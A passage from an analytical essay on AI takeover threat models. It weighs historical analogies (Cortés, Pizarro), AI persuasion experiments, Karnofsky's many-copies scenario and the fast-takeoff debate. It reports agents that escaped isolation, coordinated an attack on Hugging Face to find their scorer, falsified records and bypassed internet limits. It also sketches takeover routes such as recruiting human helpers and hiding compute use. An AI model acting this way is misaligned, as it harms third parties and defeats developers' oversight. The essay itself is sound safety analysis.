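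The tigers on the island can't form a reverse dominance hierarchy, even if they sometimes attack together. They can't agree that the human is becoming dangerous or arrange to attack before the spears are ready. So one human might have a better chance against many tigers than against the same number of humans.

### When your own side is the problem

A would-be ruler also has to get supporters to do what he wants. Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that stories about AI takeover overlook this. He borrows the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *friction*, the many things that go wrong when someone carries out a plan. Elkus thinks other people are the greatest source of friction.

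His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle of advisers and needed accurate reports about how Ukrainians would respond. But informants told spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same with senior officers, and so on up to Putin. Even with an army and a state behind him, he didn't know he was being misled, and thinking harder about false reports wouldn't necessarily have helped.

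A cleverer person might have expected the reports to be false, though, and checked them against other sources. Some friction comes from mistakes that intelligence can reduce, and some comes from facts that nobody involved knows. Elkus also describes people who defeat systems for managing them, such as Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. The drivers weren't cleverer than the companies in general, but they had a strong reason to study one rule.

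Elkus accepts that none of this decisively rules out an AI takeover. He objects that the stories treat human selfishness and stupidity only as weaknesses the machine can exploit, even though the same qualities would make people unreliable helpers.

### How did a few hundred Spaniards conquer two empires?

The best historical case against the sceptics is the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, uses it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that a small force can take over large parts of the world without overwhelming technology.

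Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let him into the capital, where Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a larger Spanish force came to arrest Cortés, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in 1520, killing many of his men, but he returned the next year with a huge army of local allies and took the city.

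Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. He arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an Inca civil war. He invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, killed his attendants and took him hostage. The Incas obeyed orders from their captured emperor, which gave Pizarro time to find allies. He then killed Atahualpa and ruled through other Incas.

Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder, and in some battles they had more cannons than he did. But his success was less complete than Kokotajlo suggests, because his attack on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513.

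Kokotajlo doubts that better equipment alone explains Cortés's success. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered the country if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and left, even though they would have known it far better than he did. He concludes that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy. They judged which promises they could break, and when to fight or negotiate, while their opponents often misjudged them.

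### Allies did most of the fighting

Kokotajlo estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final attack on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. No plausible weapon could have replaced the other 99%. Under Lanchester's square law, 500 men fighting 80,000 at once would each have to be more than 25,600 times as effective as an enemy warrior to win. Even if the enemy came one at a time, each man would have to be 160 times as effective. Having 80,000 allies made the two sides nearly equal in number.

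Kokotajlo accepts this and makes it part of his argument. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey you. A conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, uses them to win a larger fight, and repeats the process. To get from 500 followers to 100,000, Cortés needed to double his following fewer than eight times. This makes the conquest easier to understand, but it was still risky. If each of eight steps had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would work only 17% of the time.

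Seeing Cortés as the mastermind also leaves out what his allies wanted. According to a comment on the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the native peoples of Mexico were separate and often hostile groups who sought allies against one another. The people of Tlaxcala used the Spaniards to defeat the Aztecs at least as much as the Spaniards used them. After the victory, Spain mostly worked through existing local rulers and systems of tribute, and took a long time to gain direct control. In Peru, the Incas kept resisting until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

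Spain's allies could still have misjudged the situation badly. Tlaxcala got better treatment than other groups, but Spain ended up ruling them all. A weaker newcomer can become the strongest party if each local group worries more about its old enemies than about the newcomer.

Cortés also needed help to understand whom to approach. Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Nahuatl and Maya, worked with a Spaniard who had learned Maya to interpret for him. Unlike Burke at Cooper Creek, Cortés learned from the people he met.

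### Disease and steel

Many readers told Kokotajlo that he had underestimated the role of disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe eventually killed a large share of the people of the Americas, and these deaths had nothing to do with the conquerors' cleverness.

Kokotajlo replies that in Mexico, smallpox reached the capital only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the city. It also killed Cortés's allies, and he still had to fight a large and determined army in 1521. But the epidemic killed the next emperor, Cuitláhuac, within months of his taking power, and weakened the defenders before the siege. We don't know if Cortés could have conquered the capital without it.

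In Peru, an epidemic had spread and the civil war had begun before Pizarro arrived, so he could exploit a crisis he hadn't caused. Kokotajlo thinks disease helped mainly by creating this kind of chaos, and he points out that Afonso succeeded without a plague. Afonso's case is only partly comparable, though, because he was trying to hold ports rather than conquer whole empires, and he had better ships and more support from home.

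Steel and horses mattered too. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* tentatively ranks steel armour as the most important technology for Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gives this exact order only a 20% chance of being right. Kokotajlo says in his talk that the guns took two minutes to reload, and that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards had a real advantage in fights, but many of them still died in battle.

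Cortés and Pizarro are also examples selected for their success. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions in the Americas that wandered around, found little and starved, as Cortés's and Pizarro's nearly did. He argues that the successes can't all have been luck, because the two men conquered the two largest empires in the Americas. But Pizarro probably copied Cortés, so their victories are weaker evidence than if each had devised his method independently.

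### Was it intelligence?

There is no reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo agrees, saying it would be too much of a coincidence for one small region to produce so many exceptionally talented commanders at once. He believes they had more experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had little experience of invaders from another continent.

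The conquests therefore don't show that intelligence alone is enough. The conquerors brought companions, as well as equipment and methods that other people had developed, and their opponents were already divided. But the conquests undermine the common objection that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could begin to take over. Cortés had far less power than the Aztecs when he landed, and he used what he had to get more.

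To apply this to an AI, Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as greater experience. This is the weakest part of the comparison. A clever newcomer can think of taking an emperor hostage, but someone whose countrymen have tried similar things knows more about what usually happens next. Intelligence could replace some of that experience by helping the agent learn quickly from books, conversations and small attempts. It is hard to say how much, because there is no historical case of a very clever but inexperienced group invading an experienced one of average ability.

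How the opponents are organised also matters. Pizarro could give orders to an empire because its people obeyed one man, whom he had captured. A !Kung band has no such ruler to capture. A society with strong central control may be better at fighting an outsider, but it gives the outsider a single point to attack.

### Why extreme human skill looks like magic

The other evidence for what minds can do comes from individuals with unusual abilities. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025) argues that humans already do things that most people would have called impossible. The post agrees that no mind can break the laws of physics, but disputes the claim that even a superintelligent AI couldn't do anything very strange because intelligence isn't magic.

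It gives five examples. Trevor Rainbolt has identified a country from a photograph of its pavement. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a detailed picture of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight, and the drawing was nearly six metres long. Magnus Carlsen has played ten games of chess at once blindfolded. The drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his business from prison. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, persuaded two armed bank robbers over the telephone to surrender.

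The first three are good evidence that people underestimate how much skill can achieve. Someone who had never heard of Rainbolt might confidently say that a photograph of pavement doesn't contain enough information to identify a country. We should therefore be careful about saying that no mind could infer something from a small amount of evidence.

But these abilities are narrow, and most of them come from long practice. Commenters on the post mention that Rainbolt's most famous video shows only his best guesses, and that dozens of players are better than he is at the game he is known for. Playing chess blindfolded uses much the same skill as planning ahead in an ordinary game. A camera can replace much of Wiltshire's memory. None of the three skills gives a person much control over others, and one commenter says that even having a few of them wouldn't make anyone an absolute ruler.

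Guzmán and Voss are more relevant because they influenced people who had reasons to resist. But Guzmán's associates brought suitcases of cash into the prison to bribe the staff, and his brother ran much of the business outside. Guzmán's case is a better example of how wealth and loyal allies can defeat a prison than of how cleverness can.

Voss negotiated using only a telephone, but police had surrounded the building. A surrounded robber will usually do better by surrendering than by shooting, so Voss had to convince frightened people to do what was already in their interest. That takes remarkable skill, but persuading them to act against their interests would be much harder. Experiments on AI persuasion are more useful here than one negotiator's success.

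A commenter offers the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev as a better example than Guzmán. Nechayev won over his prison guards by talking to them about politics, and they carried messages to a revolutionary group outside. He did this without Guzmán's fortune, which makes it one of the clearest cases of a prisoner gaining influence through words. But he still depended on the group outside to free him, and it put its plan to assassinate the tsar ahead of rescuing him, so he stayed in prison.

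The post's defenders reply that the danger comes from combining the abilities. One person with Voss's persuasion, Carlsen's planning and Wiltshire's memory could do more than three people with one ability each. This may well be true, but the five examples don't show it, because each comes from a different person.

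## How far does an AI resemble the lone human on the island?

An AI with all of these abilities would still differ from the castaway. It has no hands, and its opponents can think and talk to each other. But it may know much more on arrival, it may not be alone, and its opponents understand offers and threats. The table compares the castaway with the kind of AI companies build now, which is software running on chips in data centres.

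| | One human among tigers | An AI among people |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Weak, but able to climb, dig and make tools | None, so it must act through computers, machines or people |
| Food or power | Has to find food | People supply the electricity and can cut it off |
| Numbers | One | As many copies as there are chips to run them |
| Knowledge at the start | What one person remembers | Much of what people have written down |
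| Opponents | Strong, but unable to plan together | They built it, watch it and can warn each other |
| Bargaining | Hardly possible | It can persuade, pay or threaten |

The table leaves out how the conflict begins. In the usual story, the tigers are dangerous from the first night, whereas most people who deal with an AI want it to work and pay to keep it running. An AI that meant to harm them could therefore prepare for a long time without opposition, but only until people became suspicious.

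### Who controls the electricity?

After reading Summerfield's remark about the chimpanzee, the humour columnist at the Pagosa Daily Post jokingly offered to compete against an AI data centre on a desert island, expecting it to run out of electricity within a couple of hours. A data centre can't look after itself. It needs power stations, cooling, spare parts and repair crews, and people run all of these.

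The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this kind of dependence matters a great deal. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lee accepts that AI may become smarter than people, but he doubts that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone. He points out that chess players start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and companies that want to keep their power. He has held a similar view since at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarised his Vox article giving five reasons not to fear rule by machines.

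Lee also argues that thinking can't replace experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. But they say that some processes, such as evolution, are too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail. Lee thinks this applies to living things, battles and elections too, so even a very clever agent would have to try things and see what happened.

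In the comments on another Understanding AI article, someone who appears to be Lee argues that if a supplier describes a rocket part wrongly, a simulation of the rocket will also be wrong, and only a real test will reveal the error. A reader replies that engineers can build a skyscraper that stands without first building several that fall, because they have learned from earlier projects. The reader adds that an AI could still need some tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people.

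Both points seem right, and together they imply that the AI's disadvantage depends on the task. An AI needs almost nothing from the physical world to write a convincing letter, but to make a new weapon it needs materials, a laboratory and someone or something to work in it.

### Does it help that the AI has read so much?

The philosopher Neil Levy has applied the cultural explanation of human success to AI. Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that people expect too much of a clever machine because they misunderstand their own success. He calls this the "Martian" intuition, after the film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by reasoning scientifically. (The astronaut is also a trained botanist with NASA's equipment, so he is hardly an example of unaided thought.)

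Levy describes an experiment in which researchers used a rake, teeth down, to pull sweets closer, and many sweets slipped between the teeth. Chimpanzees who had watched turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy what they had seen. The chimpanzees reasoned better about the rake, but copying lets people keep useful methods they don't understand. Levy concludes that an AI with a lot of processing power but no culture probably wouldn't outcompete humanity.

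One objection is that this no longer describes the leading AI systems. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model might already be able to explain how to prepare the nardoo at Cooper Creek. Levy anticipated this objection and pointed out that an AI could learn from digitised journals, newspapers and novels. But he thought this would give it only the culture of a particular moment, and that it would have to keep learning as the world changed.

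It matters whether AIs can add to culture as well as absorb it. They have already produced new results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without an experiment. In other fields, much of what people know isn't written down. Lee appears to have written in another comment at Understanding AI that important information lies "in little bits and pieces" throughout an organisation, and that workers couldn't put some of it into words even if they wanted to. An AI could learn some of this by working in the organisation, but probably not from a library.

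Levy has another reason to doubt that a single clever mind can replace a culture. Scientists tend to defend their own theories and look for faults in other people's. This makes them poor judges of their own work but helps the group, because somebody is always motivated to test each idea. Copies of one AI may not have this benefit. Every copy of KataGo overlooks the same trick with the ring of stones, so even a million copies wouldn't correct each other as different players might.

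### Can an AI talk people into helping it?

Unlike a castaway facing tigers, an AI can offer its opponents money or reasons, and this could make up for its lack of hands. Lee apparently doubts that such offers would work well. In the comments at Understanding AI, he says that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and that meeting face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anybody in person.

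*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI persuades people in text. If Lee is right, text should give AI's opponents their best chance to catch it at a disadvantage. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. For comparison, others chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

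| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, in the main analysis, no individual human did better than the AI's average.

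The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI seems to have won by saying more, so its win isn't evidence that it understands people unusually deeply.

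In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a fundraiser increased the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI increased it by about 21p.

These results make it hard to argue that an AI would be bad at persuading strangers by text. They don't show how it would compare with someone's friends, because all the human persuaders were strangers too. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The participants had also volunteered to chat for pay, and giving part of a pound to charity is very different from helping a machine that might be dangerous.

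But an AI wouldn't have to persuade everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 would help it and one in 100 would report it. If it approached 5,000 people, it would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one helper, but about 50 people would report it. An AI that can choose whom to approach, or hide what it is really asking for, could get many more helpers for each report.

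Reports of suspicious behaviour help only if somebody connects them. In his comments, Lee expects that if a stranger started asking a company's employees "weirdly specific questions", the company would probably notice and tell them not to answer. A reader replies that large organisations keep falling for fraudulent emails. People can warn each other, unlike the tigers facing the human's traps, but they often fail to do so.

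### What if there are many AIs?

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagines AIs that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely on a computer. His scenario requires neither a single agent nor superior intelligence. He assumes the AIs cooperate and want to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed.

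His argument relies on the fact that developing an AI takes far more computation than running it. If training takes C operations and one copy needs c operations a second, the computers that trained the AI could run

C / (c × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, if they took a year to train it, because there are about 31.5 million seconds in a year. With illustrative values of 10^30 for C and 10^14 for c, this is about 317 million copies. If each copy needs a thousand times as much computation, it is 317,000, which is more like the staff of a large company than the population of a large country. Karnofsky's own estimate is several hundred million, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He bases it on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

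Cortés needed local allies for about 99% of his army, and they had their own aims. An AI could try to fill its army with copies of itself instead. Each copy would need chips that belong to somebody, but the copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

Karnofsky doesn't find it very reassuring that people could switch the computers off, because the AIs might get human allies to rent servers for them, or appear to do a company's work while using its computers for something else. He also doubts that competition between AI companies would protect people. If the AIs of different companies cooperated, the important comparison would be between the total numbers and resources of AIs and those of humans.

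Lee, by contrast, assumes the other AIs would side with humans. He says anyone can have about an even chance against a chess program by playing the moves another copy of it recommends. So the contest would be between the best AI and humans helped by the second-best AI. This argument is strong if one AI is only slightly ahead, but much weaker if the second-best AI has the same hidden aims or if people can't tell whether its advice is honest.

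He also replied to Karnofsky in the comments at Understanding AI, asking how an AI with a trillion dollars and the ability to do the work of a million people would build an army. A large factory needs a permit, he wrote, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would find out what they were making, and some would report it. A factory on a remote island would first need a port and an airport, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might produce guns, but not the heavy equipment for a world war.

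Some readers thought an AI wouldn't need an army of its own. One pointed out that Amazon warehouse staff already follow packing instructions from a computer, and that drivers follow routes from their phones. An AI that took over such systems could direct people without persuading them. Another reader said they could already earn money at a remote job and use it to hire someone in a city they would never visit.

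Lee and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to, and mainly about what people will let AI control. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he wants to keep it away from weapons and other essential systems. Karnofsky expects companies to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and he thinks the AIs might end up operating robots and military drones. One reader objected that Lee's precautions would sacrifice much of the benefit of AI, which is a good reason to worry that people won't take them.

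### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together in a way their developer had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Cotra and another staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days investigating at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

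OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that would score their work, so they could get a passing score on the impossible tasks.

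The group had several advantages that a castaway lacks. Agents divided up the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments during the periods when it was active. Some risked their own scores on experiments so that others could learn from the results. About ten hours after the messages began, an agent arrived with the same task as the one that had started the exchange, and the earlier agent gave it a file of the research so far. This is a small example of AIs adding to shared knowledge and passing it on, as Levy thought they would need to.

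But they wasted much of this effort. Within hours, according to METR, the agents had worked out answers that would probably have passed. They didn't use them because a paper about the test had led them to believe that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up. Having more agents didn't correct the mistake because they shared it. A group of people who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake.

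The incident is weak evidence about a takeover, since the agents were pursuing good scores and weren't trying to control anyone. It is better evidence about how easily AIs can form a group. A company can start with thousands of separate agents and find that many have formed a coalition, so it is unsafe to assume that an AI will act alone.

The investigation also shows how hard it can be to watch so many agents. There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for three people to read, so they relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also know that their data missed some of the activity. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of what it appeared to have done, though only on a small scale. Lee is right that people can ask other AIs for help, but they then have to check those AIs' work.

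People were also slow to notice. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

### What the developers could still do

By then, many of the agents had stopped. METR found that the attack wound down after a large number of their runs ended on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many ended at once. Although the agents had broken into another company's systems, they still depended on OpenAI to keep them running. A healthy castaway doesn't depend on the tigers to stay alive, and they have to catch the castaway before they can kill.

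Over the next two months, developers repeatedly slowed their own work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

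Another incident followed in September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

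So an AI's opponents can still stop its training, refuse to release it and change the conditions in which it works. These are much greater powers than the tigers have over the human. But the developers used them on systems in their own data centres. A copy running secretly on somebody else's computers would be harder to find, and a company losing money to its rivals may be less willing to pause.

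Karnofsky expects warning signs before any takeover, but thinks people might not act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from obeying to fighting once they see a chance to win together. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. That is a personal opinion, and the events of September have already provided another, smaller warning. The pauses at least show that developers will sometimes respond when an AI has done something alarming but hasn't yet caused a disaster.

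### Would a stronger AI leave people alone?

An AI that could dominate people might still have no reason to attack them. Most species that differ greatly in power don't try to wipe each other out. Sometimes both sides benefit. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves hunt rodents among them, and the wolves usually leave the young monkeys alone. People protect bees because they pollinate crops. Sometimes it is easier to keep away, as swimmers do with jellyfish, or to pay no attention, as people do with most plankton.

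Greater ability wouldn't obviously make an AI more likely to destroy people. It would make destroying them easier, but it would also make it easier to avoid them or find ways of working with them. If an AI needed more electricity, for instance, it might seize power stations or invent a better way to generate power. We can't tell from its intelligence alone which it would choose.

This is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that a powerful AI must be an enemy, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Most pairs of species live peacefully partly because they hardly compete, but an AI that needed land, power and chips would compete with people for all three. Indifference can also be deadly, as it has been for the many rainforest species that people have driven to extinction by clearing land.

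Trade may offer people more protection. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that people might pay ants to do useful jobs, such as working in very small spaces, if ants could understand the offer. People could understand an offer from an AI, but trade protects them only while they have something to give in return. Horses worked for humans for thousands of years, until engines could do most of the same work more cheaply.

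Levy thinks people would keep one valuable thing, a different way of thinking. He argues that if groups reason better when their members disagree, AIs would want human societies to flourish as a source of ideas. He admits that AIs might be able to simulate this variety of thought instead. They might also need far fewer than eight billion people to provide it.

Even if people lived well under such an arrangement, the AIs would decide what happened to them, as a beekeeper decides where the hive goes and how much honey to take.

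## Does the gap between apes and humans show that AI could pull ahead suddenly?

Timothy B. Lee's hope that people could turn to the second-best AI for help depends on the best one not being far ahead. Some people expect a large lead to open very quickly, and they cite human evolution as a precedent. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and their brains are still alike in many ways, yet humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees. If a modest change to a brain had such a large effect, a modest improvement to an AI might too.

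### Yudkowsky's argument from brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument to the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a rapid rise in an AI's ability.) He says a human has roughly four times the cranial volume of a chimpanzee, but four chimpanzees can't replace one human. He suggests that the design of minds may contain a threshold, as when a machine becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

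He wrote that the history of apes and humans only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because a few million years leaves time for many changes, and one might have led to the next in what he called a cascade. Perhaps our ancestors got better at modelling each other, which helped them model themselves and made language possible. Language then gave an advantage to those who could outwit their neighbours. He also accepted that this might not apply at all to AIs that people build.

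Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, from November 2008, imagines two observers arguing about early humans before anyone has seen what humans can do. The sceptic says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer suggests several reasons why chimpanzees might not keep up but can't say which is right. In a comment that appears to be his, Yudkowsky agrees that the dialogue is a surface analogy and says that if it proved anything, the debate would be over. He wanted to show how absurd the truth would have sounded in advance.

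Computers might also make such a jump faster than evolution did. By Yudkowsky's figures, our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. The comparison with apes is only part of his case. He puts even more weight on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round.

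### Hanson's reply

Hanson compares the lone AI project with the team of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If an early lead in such tools could let a small group outpace everyone else, Engelbart had an excellent chance. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

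Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. This is close to the cultural explanation of human success.

Good ideas also spread to competitors. According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead over the rest tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead tends to be smaller if competitors buy from each other, use the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form that once existed on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrial societies gained a much smaller advantage over their neighbours. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information had come to spread more easily.

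Chimpanzees might have fallen so far behind because humans' advantages couldn't spread to them. A commenter on *Surprised by Brains*, probably Hanson, points out that early humans couldn't pass their useful genes on to chimpanzees, but people can copy other people's inventions, and asks what would stop the next big innovation from spreading the same way.

Yudkowsky seems to answer that people can't adopt a better mind the way they can adopt a computer mouse. Nobody can install an improved cortex in their own head, so AIs could trade improvements with each other and still leave humans behind. This is a good reason to doubt that humans would keep up with AIs, but not to expect one AI to pull far ahead of the others, because a rival company can install a better algorithm as soon as it learns how the algorithm works. A single project could stay far ahead only by keeping its secrets or by improving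 faster than its rivals can copy it.

### Was evolution trying to make chimpanzees useful?

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual progress. He expects a "slow takeoff", which he defines in *arguments about fast takeoff* as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Nick Bostrom instead calls a takeoff slow if getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

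Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems should transform the world before the strongest ones exist. He calls the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument against this, but still a weak one.

He objects that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent things. Knowledge helps groups of humans defeat groups of chimpanzees, but evolution mostly selects for what helps individuals, and it can't select for what only their distant descendants will need. It could have missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology. But AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they would already have made an AI at the "chimpanzee" stage as useful as they could.

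In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope describes another difference between human evolution and AI training. Each animal's brain starts learning almost from nothing, learns for a lifetime and then dies. Evolution takes only one small step in that time. Once culture let each generation build on what the last one had learned, progress was bound to speed up. Developers don't train AI in this wasteful way, so Pope thinks human evolution is a very bad guide to how AI will progress.

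*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that sudden jumps are also rare in fields where many people are working hard to improve something. Progress usually depends on many separate problems, and breakthroughs on all of them seldom arrive together. If progress on each of 100 equally important problems typically varies by 10 points from year to year, independently of the others, their average varies by only 10/√100, or 1 point. But the variations don't average out this way if one unsolved problem is holding back all the others, because solving it would release their gains at once.

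### Why a near miss may achieve very little

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's argument and gives only a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Culture may be of little use until an animal's other abilities are good enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) learners until someone gets it wrong. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles that average from 10 to 20. If this is why culture took off so late, natural selection had not neglected a useful ability, and an AI could have a similar jump even though its developers were pushing for useful abilities all along.

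Ngo gives only a 30% chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. For example, researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons*. The longer people overlook an idea, the bigger the jump it may cause when somebody finds it, because more computing power will be available by then. Developers also can't always train for exactly what they want, so they may train an AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, which is similar to what happened to our ancestors. Even so, Ngo says his analysis moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

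Yudkowsky responds to a longer essay by Christiano in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript. He agrees that AI progress should look somewhat different because people are aiming for general ability. But he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He gives the example that no chimpanzee has built a spaceship that gets 10% of the way to the Moon.

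He also uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. An almost-working version did exist, but only about an hour earlier. Splitting uranium atoms releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and each round multiplies the number of neutrons by a factor k. In Fermi's first successful run, k was 1.0006, which gives about 400 times the original number of neutrons after 10,000 rounds. If k were 0.9994, only about 1/400 of the original number would remain. Cumulative culture has a similar threshold.

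Christiano says that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this, but asks why the gap between them should be five years rather than five days.

The reactor is a poor comparison in one respect. An almost-working reactor is worth very little, whereas companies can sell an AI that writes most of a program or translates most of a contract. People can do the rest, as Ngo notes in a footnote. This makes Christiano's useful intermediate systems more plausible. But Yudkowsky thinks regulations and slow adoption would prevent such systems from transforming the economy. He expects world output to grow at an ordinary rate until an AI suddenly takes over, so ordinary growth today isn't evidence against his view.

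### Geniuses but not gods

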